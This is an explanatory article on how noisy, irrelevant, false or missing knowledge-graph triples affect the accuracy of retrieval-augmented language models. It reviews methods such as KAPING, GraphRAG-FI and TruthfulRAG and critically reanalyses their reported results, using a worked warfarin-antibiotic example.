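# Noisy knowledge graphs in retrieval-augmented language models: how retrieved facts lower answer accuracy, and what filtering and rewriting can do

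## Knowledge graphs in a model's prompt and the kinds of noise

A large language model can answer many questions using only the knowledge stored in its trained weights, called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps because facts change after training ends and the training text may barely mention rare facts. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds material relevant to the question and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. When the material comes from a knowledge graph, the method is called GraphRAG.

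A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). Entities are the nodes of the graph, and named relations connect them. An entity usually appears in many triples, so a program can start at one node and follow the relations to its neighbours, and then to their neighbours.

Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is the best-known graph of general knowledge. The largest medical graph in common use is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *KG-Rank* that its core contains more than 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations, and supports 25 languages. Their sample triple, (Myopia, clinically associated with, hyperglycaemia), does not specify whether either condition leads to the other. PrimeKG, a smaller graph that researchers at Harvard built for precision medicine,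 links diseases to drugs, genes and symptoms.

### From question to prompt

An early and very plain system of this kind is KAPING, short for Knowledge-Augmented language model PromptING, which Baek, Aji and Saffari (2023), in *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, built entirely from existing parts, with no extra training. Given the question "Who is the author of Lady Susan?", it works like this:

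1. Find the entities in the question. Here there is one, "Lady Susan".
2. Match each entity to a node in the graph, a step that researchers call entity linking.
3. Collect the triples attached to that node. These are the one-hop triples. A two-hop search also takes in the triples attached to the node's neighbours.
4. Select some of them. An embedding model turns the question and every triple into vectors, and the system keeps the K triples whose vectors lie closest to the question's. Baek and colleagues set K at 10.
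5. Write the selected triples as text. KAPING prints subject, relation and object in brackets, one triple to a line, with no attempt at fluent sentences (linearised triples).
6. Add an instruction above them. KAPING's reads: "Below are facts in the form of the triple meaningful to answer the question."
7. Generate the answer.

Without retrieval, a model produces an answer y with probability P(y | x′), where x′ is the question with its prompt wording. KAPING replaces this with P(y | [k′, x′]), where k′ is the block of facts preceded by its instruction, and the square brackets mean that x′ follows k′. The model's weights don't change, so the graph can affect the answer only through k′.

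Other systems vary the steps. Yang and colleagues prompt a language model to pick out the medical entities and then search UMLS. Guo, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering GraphRAG with Knowledge Filtering and Integration*, work partly with paths through the graph, which are chains of triples several hops long, rather than the single triples KAPING uses. Much of the later research aims to improve the ranking at step 4 and to rewrite the triples as sentences at step 5.

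The instruction in step 6 describes the facts as "meaningful" regardless of what the first four steps returned. Some systems go further and use a grounding instruction, which tells the model to answer only from the supplied facts. Both kinds of instruction present bad triples to the model as facts worth using.

### Where the noise comes from

Noise is retrieved content that does not help answer the question. The pipeline produces a lot of it because most of the facts around a node are irrelevant to any particular question. Baek and colleagues were early to point this out and to warn that such triples might mislead a model into a wrong answer. In one of their examples, Wikidata had 60 triples for the entity Poseidon, and most of them, such as genre and publication date, were irrelevant to the question. The number of triples can be much higher. For 27% of the questions in WebQSP, a standard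 test set, the entities in the question had more than 1,000 triples, and Yang and colleagues note that a single UMLS entity may have thousands of one-hop relations.

Searching more hops out makes the dilution much worse. When Baek and colleagues drew ten random triples from the one-hop Wikidata neighbourhood of each WebQSP question, at least one triple contained the answer for 22.58% of the questions. At two hops, the figure fell to 2.80%.

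Limiting retrieval to one hop often misses the answer, though, because it is further away in the graph. In Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, one-hop facts could answer only 40% of the questions, while two-hop facts could answer 62%. Very little of that gain remained after selection. When an embedding model ranked the triples, the top ten contained the answer for 25.44% of Mintaka questions at one hop and 26.65% at two.

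Entity linking adds its own errors. Poseidon is both a Greek god and a 2006 film, and a linker that picks the wrong one will return a neighbourhood of true facts about something else. Published scores often don't reflect these errors, because researchers conventionally start from the correct entities, which are labelled in the test sets. When Baek and colleagues switched to an automatic linker, the share of Mintaka questions that one-hop facts could answer dropped from 40% to 22%, a loss of nearly half before any ranking. KAPING still beat the same models without facts, but by a smaller margin. Real users' questions come without labels, so the lower figures are more realistic.

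### Five faults, and one example

"Noise" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may not help with another. To distinguish them with an invented example, suppose someone asks which antibiotic, metronidazole or cefalexin, is more likely to raise the risk of bleeding in a patient who takes warfarin.

Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. According to the US prescribing information in Bryant Ranch Prepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets* (2023), the liver enzyme CYP2C9 breaks down the more potent of warfarin's two forms, and metronidazole is among the drugs that inhibit the enzyme. With the enzyme inhibited, the patient's exposure to warfarin goes up, and so does the risk of bleeding. Cefalexin belongs to the cephalosporins, which do not interfere with the enzyme family that includes CYP2C9, as Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023) explain in their review *Warfarin and Antibiotics*.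 Now suppose that the system retrieves these six triples:

| Retrieved triple | Its role |
|---|---|
| (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) | On the answer path |
| (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) | On the answer path |
| (warfarin, first US approval, 1954) | Irrelevant |
| (Coumadin, metabolised by, CYP2C9) | Redundant |
| (cefalexin, inhibits, CYP2C9) | False |
| (メトロニダゾール, 阻害する, CYP2C9) | In the wrong language |

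The answer path is the set of triples that together lead from the question's entities to the answer. Here it consists of two triples that share the entity CYP2C9, and neither is useful without the other. No triple in the table links an inhibited enzyme to a higher level of the drug, so the model has to supply that step from its parametric knowledge.

The approval date is a distractor, a triple that is true but not on the answer path. It would mislead few readers. A harder distractor would be (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP3A4), which is true of warfarin's weaker form and looks just like the evidence needed to answer the question.

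Coumadin is a brand name of warfarin, as PDR's *Coumadin warfarin sodium* confirms, so the Coumadin triple repeats a fact already present. Repetition is not obviously misleading, but in a system that keeps ten triples, every duplicate takes the place of another triple, possibly half of the answer path.

The false triple differs from a triple on the answer path only in the name of the drug, and the question mentions that drug too. A ranker that scores triples by their similarity to the question will therefore probably place the false triple near the top. A fact's relevance, meaning how closely it bears on the question, is separate from its truth. If the model accepts the false triple, the two antibiotics look equally risky.

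The Japanese triple means "metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9". It is true and on topic, and its only defect is that it isn't in English, the language of the question. Graphs with labels in many languages, such as UMLS, can easily return such triples. This one also duplicates an English triple, but if the English triple were removed, the Japanese one would be the only evidence against metronidazole.

Deleting both triples produces the fifth fault, a missing answer path. This is not noise in the strict sense, since there is nothing to filter out. It is also a fault of the whole set. Every remaining triple could be true and relevant, and the set could still fail the test of sufficiency, which requires that the facts together be enough to establish an answer. Here, the only antibiotic that the remaining triples connect to CYP2C9 is cefalexin, so a model that follows its evidence faithfully will name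 the wrong drug.

The example simplifies the pharmacology and is not a guide to treatment. "Inhibits" is shorthand. The laboratory study *Metronidazole reduces the expression of cytochrome P450 enzymes in HepaRG cells* suggests that liver cells make less of the enzyme after exposure to the drug, which is not quite the same as the drug blocking it. According to the prescribing information, clinical studies have also not found consistent effects of antibiotics on warfarin levels in the blood.

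Cefalexin is not free of risk either. Vega and colleagues describe a chart review in which patients on warfarin who took cefalexin or a closely related drug had an average rise of 0.66 in their INR, a standard measure of clotting time. They suggest the effect may arise in other ways, such as through changes to gut bacteria. But Lane, Zeringue and McDonald (2014), in *Serious Bleeding Events due to Warfarin and Antibiotic Co-prescription*, placed metronidazole among the high-risk antibiotics for warfarin users and cefalexin among the low-risk ones. The comparison between the two drugs therefore holds, and the correct answer is "metronidazole", though "cefalexin is safe" would be an overstatement.

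### Test questions and scores

Four sets of questions come up again and again in this research:

- WebQSP has 4,737 questions over Freebase, an older general graph that Google has since closed, with answers up to two hops away.
- CWQ (ComplexWebQuestions) has 34,699 harder questions over the same graph, with answers up to four hops away.
- LC-QuAD 2.0 has about 30,000 questions over Wikidata and DBpedia, a graph that its makers extract from Wikipedia, and pairs each question with a formal database query.
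- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations and has no graph of its own, so researchers must choose one.

In parts of their tables, Yang and colleagues use the label "MedQA" for what appears to be MedicationQA, a different set of 690 consumer questions about drugs.

Three scores are common. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. KAPING counts an answer as correct if the output contains a correct answer or one of its listed alternative names. Hit is the share of questions for which at least one correct answer appears in the output. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gives.

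If a question has four correct answers and a model gives three names, two of them correct, the model scores a full Hit. Its F1 is only 0.57, because its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1/2. Hit and KAPING's form of accuracy are also lenient toward hedging, because an output that names both antibiotics contains the correct one and would pass. Guo and colleagues describe Hit and F1 as measures of retrieval, but their tables also give Hit scores for models that retrieve nothing, so the scores must refer to the final answers.

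Results also mix up percentages and percentage points. Across eleven language models, KAPING raised average accuracy on WebQSP, with Wikidata as the graph, from 32.85% to 50.69%. The difference is 17.84 percentage points. As a percentage of the starting score it is 54%, which sounds like a great deal more. (Ten random triples from the same neighbourhoods brought the average to 38.27%, so even careless retrieval gave these models some help. They were the models of 2023 and earlier, many of them small, with more gaps to fill than a current model has.)

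Reporting a change as a relative percentage can make an effect look larger than it is. Guo and colleagues added 30 irrelevant and incorrect paths to the retrieved material and reported a 2.29% fall in Hit on CWQ, which is a fall of 1.42 points, from 61.91 to 60.49. Yang and colleagues' headline gain of "over 18%" is a rise of 4.2 points, from 23.00 to 27.20, on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's but not whether the answer is true.

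## When retrieved facts turn right answers wrong

Retrieved facts degrade an answer when a model scores lower on a question with them than without them. Over a whole test set, adding facts from a graph changes accuracy by the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times don't affect the change.

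An average gain can therefore hide many lost answers. Suppose that adding a graph raises accuracy on 1,000 questions by five percentage points. The graph may have corrected 50 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 250 and spoiled 200. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the model gets 200 questions wrong that it would have answered correctly without the graph.

### Gains and losses in one system

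Guo and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the training questions of WebQSP and CWQ. They compared the F1 scores of its answers without retrieval and with paths from two retrieval systems, counting gains and losses separately. The first system, RoG, plans a chain of relations and looks it up in the graph. The second, GNN-RAG, selects paths with a graph neural network.

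| Result of adding the graph | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Better answer | 45.64% |
| Worse answer | 16.89% |
| Wrong with and without the graph | 9.03% |
| Right with and without the graph | 28.44% (the remainder) |

The net effect is a gain of 28.75 percentage points. For every 2.7 answers that improved, one got worse.

The 45.64% has to be a share of all cases, as in the table above, although the paper describes it in two ways. A figure caption presents it that way, but the main text calls it the share of "previously incorrect responses" that the graph corrected. If the main text were right, the 9.03% of cases that stayed wrong would be the other 54.36% of the model's original wrong answers, so the model alone would have been wrong in only 16.6% of cases. The graph would then have corrected wrong answers in 7.6% of cases and turned right answers wrong in 16.89%, a net loss. But F1 rose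 by about 21 points on both question sets when the model received RoG's paths (from 49.97 to 70.75 on WebQSP, for instance).

"Worse" answers can also be incomplete rather than wrong. When asked which countries border Greece, the model without the graph named all four in the answer key. With the graph, it left out Bulgaria, which lowers F1 but still counts as a full Hit. Some of the 16.89% may be partial losses like this.

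Guo and colleagues blame the losses on noisy retrieval and on language models' tendency to rely too heavily on retrieved facts. The split can't distinguish these causes from each other or from a missing fact. The answer about Greece, for example, contained nothing false. The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. Their example prompt begins "Based on the reasoning paths, please answer the given question", which works as a mild grounding instruction.

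### How a mismatched prompt makes a graph look harmful

Prompt wording alone can make retrieved facts appear to lower accuracy. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) first found that graph facts harmed answers to three- and four-hop questions, but retracted the finding after tracing it to the prompts.

The experiments put 125 Wikidata questions to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No retriever took part. Canedo started from the formal query that yields each question's correct answer, took the triples on its path, and filled the remaining places, up to 50, with true facts about nearby entities. The score is a form of F1 that runs from 0 to 1 and compares words, so a partly matching name earns partial credit. The experiments used three prompts:

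- The strict prompt contains a grounding instruction, "answer the question using only the provided facts", and requires a fixed format with cited evidence.
- The permissive prompt tells the model to use the supplied information along with its own knowledge.
- The plain prompt comes with no facts and asks the model to answer to the best of its knowledge.

With no facts supplied, the models scored 0.299 under the plain prompt and 0.035 under the strict prompt. They followed the grounding instruction even though it left them nothing to answer from. A reworded strict prompt gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrase. Canedo regards the drop as a property of evaluations rather than of working systems, whose retrievers return evidence. This seems to understate the risk to working systems, because entity linking sometimes fails, and a retriever that finds nothing would leave the model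 in the same position.

The faulty comparison was between the strict prompt with facts and the plain prompt without facts. It is reasonable to include the grounding instruction to make sure that the model reads the graph, and to drop it from the run without facts because it no longer seems to apply. But the two runs then differ in both facts and instructions, while the results table lists the whole difference as the graph's effect. The table below gives the change in F1 from adding facts under three pairs of prompts.

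| Prompt with facts / prompt without facts | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict / plain (retracted) | gain | gain | −0.082 | −0.338 |
| Strict / strict | +0.809 | +0.521 | +0.268 | +0.147 |
| Permissive / plain | +0.699 | +0.234 | +0.061 | −0.120 |

The apparent harm disappears when both runs use the strict prompt, but the four-hop gain of 0.147 is weak evidence of a benefit. Only 12 questions are four-hop, seven of them showed no benefit, and the average gain falls to 0.028 without the two largest.

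The retraction doesn't show that graphs are harmless at four hops either. When the prompt let the models combine the facts with their own knowledge, they scored 0.425, compared with 0.545 under the plain prompt with no facts. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but the prompts again differ, so the wording may explain some or all of it. Canedo did not test the permissive prompt without facts, which would be needed to settle the question.

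Even if a matched comparison showed a real loss, the cause could be missing facts rather than distractors. The supplied triples contained the answer for only four of the 12 questions, and distractors did no measurable harm in Canedo's other tests as long as the answer path was present. An effect of depth would also be hard to tell apart from a difference between the two benchmarks, because all the three- and four-hop questions come from QALD and all the shorter ones from LC-QuAD 2.0.

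Blaming the triples for the gap was a mistake, but the retracted comparison is still useful to a team choosing between a strict graph system and a bare model. On these four-hop questions, the graph system scored 0.208 and the bare model 0.545, so users would get worse answers from the graph system whatever the cause.

It remains unknown how much the grounding instruction lowers F1 when the right facts are present, because the measured effect depends on how the answers are scored. The strict prompt requires a line that starts with "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allows free prose, some of which Canedo's scoring program can read only with a backup routine. The strict prompt appears to score 0.045 lower in F1 than the permissive prompt with that routine on, but 0.039 higher with it off. Both differences are statistically significant and come from the same set of answers.

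### Why a model that knows the answer has little to gain

The Llama 2 model in the four-way split dates from 2023 and did poorly without a graph. A stronger model answers more questions correctly on its own, so there are fewer answers that a graph can correct and more that it can make wrong.

This became a public argument in medicine in 2026, when Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they tested two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on MedQA, HealthBench (which grades free-text answers against physician-written criteria) and a set of real clinical queries.

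UpToDate objected to the study's "limited, non-reproducible sample" and to its lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard (Spichak, 2026). The researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set of clinical queries. For understanding retrieval, a more basic problem is that the study compared whole products. The clinical tools use retrieval, but they may also run on weaker models, and readers can't tell from the comparison which of these matters.

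Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, asked whether a knowledge graph helps a given model. They first tried to reproduce some of the Nature Medicine figures. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on MedQA, compared with the reported 94.2%. The reported HealthBench score of 88 matched only the Consensus subset, which has fewer criteria and no penalties. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5, and even the benchmark's ideal answers scored only about 47.

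The main experiment used PrimeKG, loaded into a graph database, and gave its facts to four OpenAI models in two ways. The simple method searched for nodes similar to the question and supplied the triples around them. In the other method, a separate model, GPT-4.1, wrote database queries that could run over several hops, with up to two rounds of correction when a query failed or returned nothing. The percentages below are accuracy on MedQA.

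| Answering model | No graph | Simple retrieval | Model-written queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The largest change is a fall of 3.4 points. With 150 to 200 questions per test, the margins of error are 4 to 7 points, so the results are consistent with no effect, a small gain or a small loss. The results are also averages, so a net change near zero could mean that the graph changed no answers or that it corrected about as many as it spoiled.

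In an earlier pilot, the graph seemed to help the weakest model by 25 percentage points and hurt the strongest by 12.5. The pilot had only eight questions, so those effects amount to two questions and one question, and the pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru then built a graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms, which could not have been in any model's training data. On four-option questions about them, the models scored 21% to 23% without the graph, about what guessing would give, and 98.7% to 100% with the same query-writing method. Another test used a graph that combined real and invented facts. On 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, every model scored 100% with or without the graph. On 80 invented facts, accuracy rose from 22.5%–32.5% to 100%.

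These conditions are close to ideal for a graph. The researchers wrote the questions so that the graph could answer them, and a simple database lookup with no language model also scored 100% in the mixed test. The benefit doesn't depend on the graph format either. In a further test with 40 invented facts, the model scored 20% alone and 100% with either the source text in its prompt or the facts extracted into a graph. The graph's advantage there was that it needed half as many calls to a language model.

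Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only when the decisive fact lies outside what the model learned in training, and that PrimeKG's facts mostly lie inside it. The results with invented facts do show that a graph can help enormously when the model can't otherwise have the answer, but the explanation for PrimeKG is less certain. GPT-4.1 nano got almost 29% of the MedQA questions wrong without the graph, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet it gained at most 1.4 points. The model may have learned the relevant facts but used them badly, or PrimeKG may have lacked the facts needed to answer those questions. The 82% success rate of the database queries doesn't show which explanation is right, because a query counted as successful if it returned anything at all.

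Models may also fail to recall public data they were trained on. Wikidata is almost certainly in the training data of all six models that Canedo tested, yet they scored 0.699 higher on one-hop questions with Wikidata facts than without them, even when they were free to use their own knowledge. The prompts in that comparison didn't match, but a gap that large is hard to explain by wording.

A model can also answer correctly about a fact that was absent from its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without a graph, the models picked the right drug about 84% of the time, apparently because drug names give clues about what the drugs do. A name ending in "-penem", for example, points to an antibiotic. The clearest failure was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood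 cancer, whose name gives no such clue. The models got it right once in 12 attempts, and the graph supplied the answer. So the useful test is whether the model can recall the fact or work it out, which is harder to establish than whether the fact is new.

Both authors have addresses at samyama.ai, and their experiments use the samyama-graph database, so they have an interest in concluding that graphs help with private data. The failure to improve MedQA results goes against that interest, which makes it somewhat more believable. The invented-fact result favours their product, but anyone would expect it when a model is given the answer to a question it could otherwise only guess at.

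### Merging two answers by confidence

If a model sometimes answers better without the graph, a system could produce one answer with the graph and one without it, then decide what to keep. This approach always retrieves, unlike gates that decide beforehand whether to retrieve. Guo and colleagues built it into GraphRAG-FI, which has a filtering module that removes unhelpful paths and an integration module that combines the two answers.

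GraphRAG-Integration relies on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, and the system treats the probability of an answer as the model's confidence in it. It then works as follows:

1. Ask the model for a list of answers with the graph paths in the prompt, and keep each answer whose confidence is at least τ_G.
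2. Ask for a list without the graph, and keep each answer whose confidence is at least τ_L.
3. Merge what remains of the two lists.

Guo and colleagues set τ_G between 0.4 and 0.5, and τ_L at 1, the maximum possible probability. An unaided answer is therefore accepted only if the model gives it a probability of 1, to within rounding, while an answer that draws on the graph can be accepted at a much lower probability. In the question about Greece, this procedure restored Bulgaria to the list.

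The thresholds do useful work. When Guo and colleagues merged the two lists without them, F1 was 66.07 on WebQSP and 48.91 on CWQ, which is lower than with the graph alone. The ablation, in which they added each module to RoG separately and then together, gives a less flattering picture of integration:

| System | WebQSP Hit | WebQSP F1 | CWQ Hit | CWQ F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 86.73 | 70.75 | 61.91 | 54.95 |
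| RoG + filtering | 87.40 | 73.41 | 63.86 | 57.25 |
| RoG + integration | 89.00 | 71.88 | 64.25 | 55.19 |
| RoG + both | 89.25 | 73.86 | 64.82 | 55.12 |

On CWQ, adding integration to filtering raises Hit by 0.96 points but lowers F1 by 2.13 points, which cancels nearly all of the F1 gain from filtering. CWQ F1 also falls with the two other retrievers that Guo and colleagues tried, from 60.96 to 60.34 with GNN-RAG and from 54.71 to 52.52 with SubgraphRAG, which supplies single triples instead of paths.

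The likely reason is that merging adds names. An extra name can't lower Hit, but a wrong one lowers F1, especially when a question has only one correct answer. About 76% of CWQ's test questions have a single answer, compared with half of WebQSP's, so wrong names lower F1 more on CWQ.

Guo and colleagues also offer evidence that confidence tracks correctness, but their figures seem off. Applying the threshold of 1 to the unaided model's answers raised its Hit on WebQSP from 66.15 to 84.17 and its F1 from 49.97 to 76.74, which is higher than the complete GraphRAG-FI system's 73.86. Because a filter only removes answers, it can't raise Hit, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, unless the candidate lists were different to begin with or the calculation left out questions for which no answer survived. The filtered scores probably cover only the questions on which the model was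 confident. If so, they support a link between confidence and correctness but don't show that the threshold improved the model's F1 by 27 points.

Suppose that, for the question about warfarin and the two antibiotics, the model names metronidazole without the graph and, misled by the false triple, cefalexin with the graph. If it is confident enough in both answers, the merged output contains both drugs, which doesn't help someone who has to choose one.

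### Treating new doubt as a sign of conflict

*TruthfulRAG* (Liu, Shang and Zhang, 2025) uses the model's confidence in almost the opposite way. It keeps retrieved facts that lower the model's confidence, on the theory that such facts contradict outdated or mistaken information in the model.

TruthfulRAG starts from text passages rather than an existing graph. A language model extracts triples from the passages, and the system joins them into a small graph. It then finds the entities and relations closest to the question, follows the graph for two hops from each of those entities, and keeps the ten paths that cover the most of them. Next, the model answers the question once with no context and once with each path. For every answer the system computes the average entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens:

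H = −(1/L) Σₜ Σᵢ pₜᵢ log₂ pₜᵢ

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜᵢ is the probability of the i-th most likely token at position t. The entropy is 0 when the model is certain of every token and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two tokens at every position.

The system then subtracts the entropy without context from the entropy with a given path. If the difference, ΔH, is above a threshold τ, the path counts as "corrective" and can go into the final prompt; other paths are left out. Liu and colleagues set τ at 1 for GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, and at 3 for Qwen2.5 7B. They also set all the system's top-k cut-offs to 10. If that includes the number of tokens in the entropy sum, H can't exceed log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Few paths would then be likely to pass Qwen's threshold, because a path would have to take the model from near certainty to an almost even spread over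 ten tokens, averaged over the whole answer.

Liu and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy across four question sets from 68.6% with ordinary retrieval to 78.8% for GPT-4o mini, and from 62.2% to 81.3% for Mistral. Its margin over FaithfulRAG, the best competing method, is much smaller, at 0.2 to 2.3 points depending on the model.

In an ablation with GPT-4o mini, adding the entropy filter to the extracted graph raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.9 points, depending on the question set. Without the graph, the filter raised accuracy by 3.5 to 15.9 points over ordinary retrieval, so the filter and the graph seem to fix many of the same errors.

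The tests also favour a method that follows the retrieved text. One of the sets, FaithEval, measures whether a model follows its context even when that context is counterfactual. Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini scored 11.2% on the conflict version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, and 68.7% on the version without conflicts, which suggests that the expected answers follow the altered passages. High accuracy on such questions means that the model replaced its own answer with the retrieved one. It is little evidence of how the method performs when the model was right and the retrieved fact is wrong.

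TruthfulRAG also did slightly better than ordinary retrieval when there was no conflict, scoring 93.2% against 89.9% on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, and 98.3% against 97.9% on SQuAD. The MuSiQue result is hard to reconcile with the selection rule. GPT-4o mini could answer only 45.6% of those questions unaided, so the paths must often have supplied facts it lacked. Such a path should usually make the model more certain, and the rule as Liu and colleagues state it would discard that path.

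In the warfarin example, a model that correctly favours metronidazole would probably become more certain when given the true triple that metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9, and less certain when given the false triple that cefalexin does. If its uncertainty rose by more than the threshold, TruthfulRAG would discard the true triple and keep the false one.

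## Irrelevant, false and missing facts

When retrieval lowers accuracy, the model may have read irrelevant facts, relied on false ones or never received the fact it needed. Real retrieval tends to produce all three problems at once, so ordinary test scores can't separate their effects. Researchers can try to separate them by editing the retrieved facts and asking the same questions again, though some of these experiments change two things at a time.

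### Irrelevant facts around an intact answer path

To isolate the effect of irrelevant facts, Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt and replaced 25%, 50% and finally all of the other triples with triples from another question's subgraph. The test used the same 125 questions and 50-triple subgraphs as the experiments on the grounding instruction, with four of the six models and the strict prompt.

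F1 was 0.579 with no replacements and 0.583 when all the surrounding triples were replaced with unrelated ones. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.019 to +0.031, so a loss of much more than 0.02 is unlikely. A model that can answer a question without a graph can still answer it when the surrounding triples are unrelated, which would hide any harm, so Canedo separately analysed the 48 questions that the models could not answer at all without a graph. F1 rose by 0.015 on those, but with so few questions the data are also consistent with a loss of 0.035.

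Canedo concludes that retrieval precision, the share of retrieved triples that belong with the question, does not matter. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. The answer path averages 23 of the 50 triples, so even the most diluted prompts were only about half unrelated. The experiment also used no retriever, and all the unrelated triples for a given question came from one other question. They form a coherent block about another subject, which may be easier to ignore than the scattered mistakes of a real retriever.

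The starting prompts also contained distractors. Canedo counts facts about nearby entities as relevant to the question, so these prompts have a precision of 1.00 even though about half of their triples are off the answer path. The test therefore compares one kind of distractor with another, and the replacements are probably easier to ignore. In a prompt about warfarin, a fact about a Korean university is less likely to mislead the model than a fact about a different liver enzyme.

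Canedo's test of subgraph size is better evidence on whether distractors do harm. On the 77 questions that ran at all three sizes, six models scored 0.752 with the answer path alone, 0.737 with 25 triples and 0.730 with 50. Scores fell as triples were added, but none of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The interval for the change from the answer path alone to 25 triples runs from −0.075 to +0.029. In another of Canedo's experiments, the score was 0.604 with the answer path alone and 0.578 with the full set. A real loss of two or three points could easily go undetected with this many questions.

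Padding 50 triples to 200 with material from other questions changed F1 by +0.007, and this interval is narrow (−0.006 to +0.018). Canedo did not compare the bare path directly with 200 triples.

Adding unrelated triples did worsen one measure, the faithfulness of the citations that the strict prompt requires, which fell from 0.914 to 0.888. The paper defines faithfulness as the share of cited triples that match a triple in the supplied subgraph. An irrelevant triple from the prompt would match, so if the scoring program followed that definition, the models must have misquoted or invented a larger share of the triples they cited, which is arguably worse than citing irrelevant ones. Canedo instead concludes that the models cited irrelevant triples more often, which would make sense only if the program compared the citations with the original subgraph.

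### Why a falling curve can mislead

In contrast, Guo and colleagues found that average F1 rose at first and then declined as the system retrieved more paths for each question. They attribute the decline to noise.

The curve compares different questions, though, rather than the same question with more and more paths. A retriever returns many paths when the entities in a question have many relations or when the question has many correct answers, and such questions may be harder regardless of how much the system retrieves. For instance, when a question has many correct answers, the model has more names it can leave out.

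Canedo's data show how large this kind of error can be. The program skipped the 25-triple test for any question whose subgraph already had fewer than 25 triples. The remaining questions were easier, with none above three hops. As a result, before the restriction to 77 shared questions, F1 was 0.737 for prompts with 25 triples and 0.591 for the bare answer path, so distractors appeared to raise F1 by 0.146.

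Guo and colleagues tested RoG on the same questions with and without 30 bad paths, written by a GPT model, added to its retrieved material. On CWQ, the bad paths lowered Hit by 1.42 points, a net loss of about 50 questions out of 3,531, and F1 by 1.23 points. On WebQSP, Hit fell by 0.86 points and F1 by 1.94.

These losses are small for 30 bad paths, especially since the reader was the small Llama 2 model. They also don't contradict Canedo's result. Some of the added paths were false and others merely irrelevant, and the test can't separate the losses caused by each kind.

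### When the answer path is missing

Canedo also replaced each question's whole subgraph with another question's, which removed the answer path. F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 under the strict prompt and from 0.627 to 0.231 under the permissive prompt, which lets models use their own knowledge.

Almost all of that remaining 0.231 comes from parametric knowledge. With the wrong subgraph, F1 was 0.551 on questions that a model could already answer without a graph, and 0.006 on questions where it had no prior knowledge. A model using a company's private graph would have no prior knowledge for nearly every question.

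Canedo interprets the score of 0.005 as models declining to answer, as the grounding instruction requires when the facts don't contain the answer. The result may therefore be less bad than it looks, because F1 gives zero to a refusal as well as to a confident wrong answer, but a refusal doesn't mislead the user.

It is less clear whether unrelated facts lower accuracy more than just lacking the right facts. The score under the permissive prompt, 0.231, is 0.068 lower than the score under the plain prompt with no facts, but the two prompts are worded differently, so the gap is hard to interpret. The direction of the change also differs between models. GPT-5 scored higher with the wrong subgraph (0.387) than with none (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 with the wrong subgraph.

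Retrieving the wrong subgraph is a realistic failure. One of Canedo's questions asks where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but the entity linker chose a different Alexander. The supposedly correct subgraph so contains facts about other people, including the racing driver Jenson Button.

More often, a graph has most of the relevant facts but lacks one. Canedo tested only a complete swap, but Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested partial losses in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*. They deleted triples from the graph behind WebQSP and CWQ and ran three systems on what was left: RoG; ToG, in which a language model explores the graph step by step; and G-Retriever, which extracts a compact subgraph and encodes it for the model.

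They deleted triples either at random (5%, 10% or 20% of all triples) or by removing a single triple from one of the shortest paths between the question's entity and the answer. Accuracy here is the average share of a question's correct answers that appear in the output.

| System and question set | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 76.75 | 72.15 | 65.43 | 50.46 |
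| RoG, CWQ | 57.49 | 53.23 | 52.95 | 35.40 |
| ToG, WebQSP | 44.19 | 41.61 | 38.25 | 34.63 |
| ToG, CWQ | 48.94 | 46.14 | 44.56 | 34.39 |
| G-Retriever, WebQSP | 53.43 | 50.88 | 49.36 | 29.72 |
| G-Retriever, CWQ | 35.39 | 33.78 | 33.56 | 14.86 |

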